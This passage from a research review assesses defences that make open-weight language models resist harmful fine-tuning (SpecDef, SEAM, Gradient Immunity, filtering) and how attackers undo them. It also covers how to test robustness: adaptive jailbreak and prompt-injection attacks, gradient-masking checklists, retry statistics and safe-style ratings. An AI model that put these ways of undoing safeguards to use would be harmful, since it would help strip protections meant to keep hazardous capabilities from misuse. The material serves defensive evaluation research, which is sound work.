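The paper's method, SpecDef, picks a few weight matrices and makes them stretch their inputs much more in certain directions. It then adds layers that shrink the result by the same amount, so the model's answers stay the same. With a multiplier of 10,000, fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on hazardous biology broke the model within about a dozen steps at all five step sizes. Before any attack, scores on general tests changed by at most one point, even with much larger multipliers. However, SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons for releasing weights.

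Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands the method can undo it at a moderate cost. The proof assumes that the data have a limited size and that the functions between the weight matrices don't greatly amplify their inputs or change slope too sharply. Under these assumptions, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without limit while keeping the answers the same. If a network has n layers and its most extreme matrix stretches some input by a factor of M, the attacker can reduce the largest stretch to

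M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1)·n layers. For M = 1,000,000 and k = 3, this means adding up to twice as many layers as the network already had and reducing the largest stretch to 100.

The number of parameters an attacker needs therefore grows much more slowly than the defender's multiplier. In a test on a small model, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 took about four times as many parameters, and undoing one of 10 million took about ten times as many. SpecDef also does not hide the added layers, so an attacker may be able to merge them back into the original ones.

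The proof covers only defences that work through curvature. A defender could also try to trap the attack at a poor solution or start it far from a good one. Rosati and colleagues reject both options based on earlier research, but don't prove them impossible. TAR tries something like the first, and filtering arguably tries the second. Rosati and colleagues also leave open whether a defence could slow only harmful training. For now, they see convergence-rate control as protection against people who remove a safeguard by accident, and suggest hardware checks or encryption against determined attackers.

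### Making harmful training damage the model

SEAM takes a different approach and tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, compute two gradients, g_h on harmful answers and g_b on harmless ones. An attacker's step of size η moves the weights by −η·g_h, which changes the loss on harmless answers by about

−η · (g_h · g_b)

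If the gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, so the step raises the loss on harmless answers. SEAM therefore trains the model to make the cosine of the angle between them as low as possible:

minimise  L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · cos(g_h, g_b)

L_unlearn raises the loss on harmful answers, so the attacker has to take more damaging steps to lower it. L_refuse trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Without L_refuse, the model performed close to random guessing before any attack.

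On Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, SEAM lowered average general ability only from 51.6% to 50.8%. To test unfamiliar attacks, Wang and colleagues trained it on seven categories of harmful request and attacked it with seven others:

| Attacker's step size | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, undefended | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 27.1% | 11.7% | 51.9% | 49.7% |
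| 2.5 times larger | 78.5% | 1.5% | 50.2% | 47.7% |
| 4 times larger | 79.2% | 0.0% | 49.1% | 37.3% |
| 10 times larger | 77.5% | 0.0% | 48.9% | 26.6% |

Strong attacks ruined the model, as intended. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if harmfulness exceeds 10% and general ability stays above 30%. By that standard, the weakest attack in the table narrowly succeeded.

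SEAM doesn't simulate a whole attack, but it makes the gradients oppose each other only at the weights the developer releases. Zloczower and colleagues point out that nothing maintains this kind of link between gradients as the attacker changes the weights. They didn't test SEAM, but they tested two other self-destructing defences and four defences of other kinds by continuing an attack for three passes through the attack data. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, although in several it had also lost general ability.

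Wang and colleagues tried several attacks adapted to SEAM and report that it withstood them. They leave open whether an attack designed to preserve general ability could get around it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) that SEAM does not protect against attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

### What the attacker must be unable to do

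Some researchers defend against a determined attacker by changing what the developer releases. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) add a fixed layer that blocks the training signal from harmful examples but lets the signal from harmless ones through. They assume the developer can protect this layer, for example with encryption, and the attacker has one graphics card and about a hundred harmful examples. The defence therefore doesn't apply to a fully open model, whose users can delete the layer.

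| Method | What the developer specifies | What the attacker must lack |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The dangerous subject | Good text on the subject, for training or for the prompt |
| DETER | The subject and examples of it | Enough text and computing power to teach the subject |
| SpecDef | Nothing about the attack | The skill to recognise the change and the computing power to undo it |
| SEAM | Harmful and harmless examples | A way to learn harmful answers without losing general ability |
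| Gradient Immunity | Harmful examples | A way to remove the protected layer |

Most of these methods still require designers to choose subjects or examples in advance, but not attacks. A biology filter can work against a fine-tuning method nobody has thought of, but it offers no protection for subjects its designers left out. SpecDef avoids this choice only by blocking all fine-tuning.

Filtering assumes that an attacker lacks good training data, and this may be the most expensive assumption for an attacker to overcome. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can usually afford thousands more, but suggests that getting good training data could be a real obstacle. The WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to produce, and data on genuinely dangerous work might require rarer expertise. However, only one attacker has to assemble the data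 and share the resulting model.

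## How should robustness to unseen attacks be tested?

TAR, BaRT and several other safeguards did well in their designers' tests and then failed when other researchers tested them. Nobody can try every possible attack, so anyone who reports a test has to state which attacks were new to the safeguard, how hard the attacker tried, and the limits of the robustness claim.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

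*What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* proposes three labels that distinguish distortions never used in training from new settings of distortions that were.

One decoder from the analysis illustrates all three. Its training included colour changes and Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The training blur always used a 3×3-pixel window. The table shows the percentage of bits the decoder got wrong before and after this training. Random guessing would get about 50% wrong.

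| Distortion in the test | Label | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, 3×3 window | In training, same range | 1.6% | 0.01% |
| Blur, 7×7 window | In training, outside the range | 48.9% | 7.5% |
| Random black and white pixels | Never in training | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| Resizing by a factor of 0.9 | Never in training | 23.4% | 36.9% |

The large improvement in the 7×7 result shows that the training extended to wider blur. It is little evidence about distortions the designers hadn't thought of, because they had already thought of blur. A researcher who counts any new setting as unseen could still present it as success against a new distortion. The last two rows do test distortions the designers hadn't thought of, and they show opposite results. A tester who tried only one of them could have concluded either that the training generalises well or that it does harm, depending on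 which one they tried.

An attack's settings can be a poor guide to how much it changes the picture. Blur, for example, has a nominal strength as well as a window size, and in training the strength ranged from 1.0 to 2.5. Raising it from 1.0 to 2.5 increases the average squared change to the pixels by only about 30% with a 3×3 window, which cuts off most of the extra blur, but nearly triples it with a 9×9 window. The analysis therefore reports the measured change to the picture next to each error rate.

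Designers also partly fit a safeguard to an attack if they use the attack to decide when to stop training or which version to release, even if it isn't in the training data. Accidents can have a similar effect, as with the software fault that had already exposed TAR to every data order in its tests. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends building the final attack only after the defence is fully specified. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new attack that accounts for the change.

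### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates robustness

An attack that was absent from training can still be a poor test if nobody adapted it to the defence. Published attacks are known to work against older defences, and a new defence may stop them in ways that an informed attacker could easily get around. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper on defending Google's language model, accepts fixed attacks as a baseline but warns that a resourceful attacker will probably optimise against the defence in use.

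Almost no designers of image classifiers tested their defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did in 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences, chosen to represent different ideas. Their attacks got past all thirteen and, in most cases, reduced accuracy to that of an undefended model. One design team did not reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

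The new attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had given the attack a poor objective to maximise. Suppose a defence combines a classifier with a detector that rejects altered images. If an attack maximises the sum of the two errors, it may fool the classifier by a huge margin, but the detector may still catch it. Even a perfect optimiser would fail with that objective, because a higher total error doesn't always mean a better attack.

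One way around such a defence is to alter the attacked picture until the model's internal activations match those for an ordinary picture of something else. Any part of the defence that relies on those activations then receives almost the same input for both pictures.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that training on weak attacks can make a defence less robust. Several teams had combined their own defence with adversarial training and reported that the combination was stronger than either alone. Many of these combinations were in fact less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training often failed to find images that fooled the model.

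*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences it studied. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language-model agents can break published image defences on their own. If agents can do this work cheaply, a defence can't rely on attackers lacking the skill or patience to study it.

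The same problem recurred with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as an email). Most of the original tests had found attack success rates near zero. The re-test used adaptive attacks, which repeatedly propose a prompt, score the model's response, and use the score to propose better prompts. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

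Three of the defences trained a model on examples of attacks. One of them let through 2% of the attacks in a standard fixed collection but 96% of adaptive attacks. The paper compares this with early work on images, where training on a fixed set of changes also failed to generalise and only methods like Mądry's, which search for new damaging changes during training, gave meaningful robustness.

Automated attacks can miss weaknesses too. More than 500 people entered a competition to break some of the same defences. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

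A strong attack can also make a defence look worse than it is. If a program grades the attacks, the search may find outputs that fool the grader without doing what the attacker wanted. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Passing a checklist for gradient masking

Some designers test for gradient masking with a checklist from *Obfuscated Gradients*. It has five warning signs:

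- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attacker who sees only the outputs does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fails.
- Random guessing finds adversarial pictures that the gradient attack misses.
- Allowing a larger change doesn't make the attack more successful.

None of these signs should appear if the attack is working properly. For example, an attacker with full access can always ignore the extra information, so it should do at least as well as one with less access. The signs are good evidence of masking when they appear, but designers began to treat their absence as proof that there was no masking.

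*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents Parametric Noise Injection as a counterexample. This defense adds random noise inside a network and learns how strong the noise should be. In its designers' tests, it showed none of the five signs of gradient obfuscation. Popovic and colleagues combined it with adversarial training on 100 classes of ImageNet and compared the combination with adversarial training alone.

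| Model | Accuracy, ordinary gradient attack | Accuracy, gradient averaged over 25 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.9% | Not needed, as the model has no noise |
| Adversarial training with noise | 60.6% | 44.5% |

The noise seemed to add almost ten points of robustness, but when the attack used EOT to average it out, the model was six points less robust than without the noise. The checklist probably missed this because the noise only made each attack step less accurate. More steps and larger changes still helped the attacker, so nothing looked unusual.

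Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an expectation over transformation (EOT) attack to the checklist, but warn that this may not catch every case either. Plain EOT had little effect on a randomised defence that Sitawarin and colleagues later broke with a better averaging method.

### What happens when an attacker can retry

Suppose one run of an attack succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

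1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of success in one run | 5 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | Almost 100% |

An attack that fails four times out of five sounds weak, but an attacker who runs it five times will probably succeed.

An average over random seeds can mislead because an attacker needs only one successful run. Suppose a fine-tuned model answers 25% of hazardous questions correctly in four runs, no better than guessing, and 65% in a fifth. The average of 33% suggests that the safeguard mostly held, but the attacker would keep the fifth model and discard the others, much as Qi and colleagues did when they re-ran attacks on TAR.

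Averaging over different attacks can overstate robustness, since an attacker can try every attack on each picture. *Obfuscated Gradients* therefore suggests finding the most successful attack for each picture before averaging over pictures.

A few failed attacks are weak evidence of safety. An attack with a 45% chance of success would still fail five independent runs in a row about 5% of the time, so five failures are barely enough to rule out a 45% success rate at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a 1% success rate takes about 300 failures in a row.

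The formula assumes that runs are independent, which may not be true. Suppose that for half of all pictures, each run of an attack has a 40% chance of removing the watermark, and for the rest it has no chance. The average success rate is 20%, but five runs per picture remove 46% of the watermarks instead of the 67% that the formula gives, and no number of runs removes more than half.

The attacker also needs to know when an attack has worked. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can check by questioning it after every run, but someone who makes five altered copies of a watermarked picture and can't query the detector doesn't know which copy to post. If each copy has a 20% chance of evading the detector, the one they choose still has only a 20% chance. A tester therefore needs to report how many attempts the attacker gets and what the attacker learns after each.

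### What a safe's rating promises

Any safe can be opened with enough effort, and nobody claims otherwise. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) explains that buyers compare safes by how long they take to open, with what resources, and how much evidence the burglar leaves. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers of open-weight models limit their claims in the same way.

Their example is the TL-15 rating, which means a safe withstands expert attackers with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. According to *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, published by the safe seller American Security Safes, two testers may use tools such as grinding points, pressure devices and drills up to half an inch wide. They succeed if they open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches. The clock runs only while they are using the tools.

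Under ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), testers of a TL-15 safe attack only the door and front face, so the rating doesn't cover the rest of the body. A separate rating, TL-15X6, covers the door and the whole body.

A claim about a machine-learning safeguard's robustness needs a few terms that a claim about a safe doesn't. It should specify how much the attack may degrade the image, because someone removing a watermark usually wants a good picture. It should also state the false positive rate, because a detector can flag innocent people's work. The numbers in this table are invented to show how specific a claim would need to be.

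| Part of the claim | Image watermark | Detector of AI-written text | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Compression, crops, rotation up to 30° and redrawing with named generators | Synonym substitution and named paraphrasers, including ones trained against detectors | Fine-tuning of all weights or with LoRA, using any data order or learning-rate schedule |
| Budget | One hour on one graphics card and 100 detector queries per picture | Ten rewrites per text and no detector queries | 1,000 steps per run, 10,000 examples and 40 runs |
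| Quality the attacker must preserve | Most people can't tell the result from the original | Readers judge that the meaning is unchanged | General test scores fall by no more than a tenth |
| False alarms | One unmarked picture in 10,000 | 1% of human texts, including ones corrected by a language model | 2% of harmless requests refused or answered with nonsense |
| Result | Share of marks still detected after the best attack on each picture | Share of AI texts still caught after the best rewrite of each | Highest score on hazardous questions in any run |

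Leaving out one row can make the others meaningless. For example, an attacker can remove any watermark if there is no limit on how much they may damage the picture. Anyone making the claim for the open-weight model also needs to say which attacks it excludes, such as those that alter the model's internal activations without fine-tuning.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out such a test for defences that check a language-model agent's actions before it takes them. It specifies the defences and a set of 629 security cases, and the attacker knows each defence's rules. Besides successful attacks, it measures how much useful work the agent can still do compared with an undefended one, how often the agent has to ask a person for approval, and how much overhead the checking adds. It also states in advance which results would count for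 and against the defences, so nobody can reinterpret a bad result afterwards.

Even a careful rating covers only the attacks its testers tried. Blaze notes that many safes that are hard to break by force have locks that a trained person can open without leaving evidence, by turning the dial and interpreting small mechanical clues. Tools that improve after a safe is rated can also shorten the time it withstands attack, so Blaze treats ratings as guidelines for comparing safes rather than guaranteed minimum times. Generative models and fine-tuning methods are less well understood than drills and steel and change much faster, so a claim about the robustness of a watermark or a model should give the test date and tool versions.

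Safe ratings also assume conditions that favor the attacker, since testers work in a laboratory without interruption. Blaze reports that a container rated at zero minutes under a US government standard may take an hour or more to open in practice. Someone attacking a downloaded model already has laboratory conditions, because nobody will interrupt them and a failed run wastes only computing time. Because one attacker can share the modified model, the budget in a claim about open weights should match that of the most capable person who might modify and share it, not that of a typical user.
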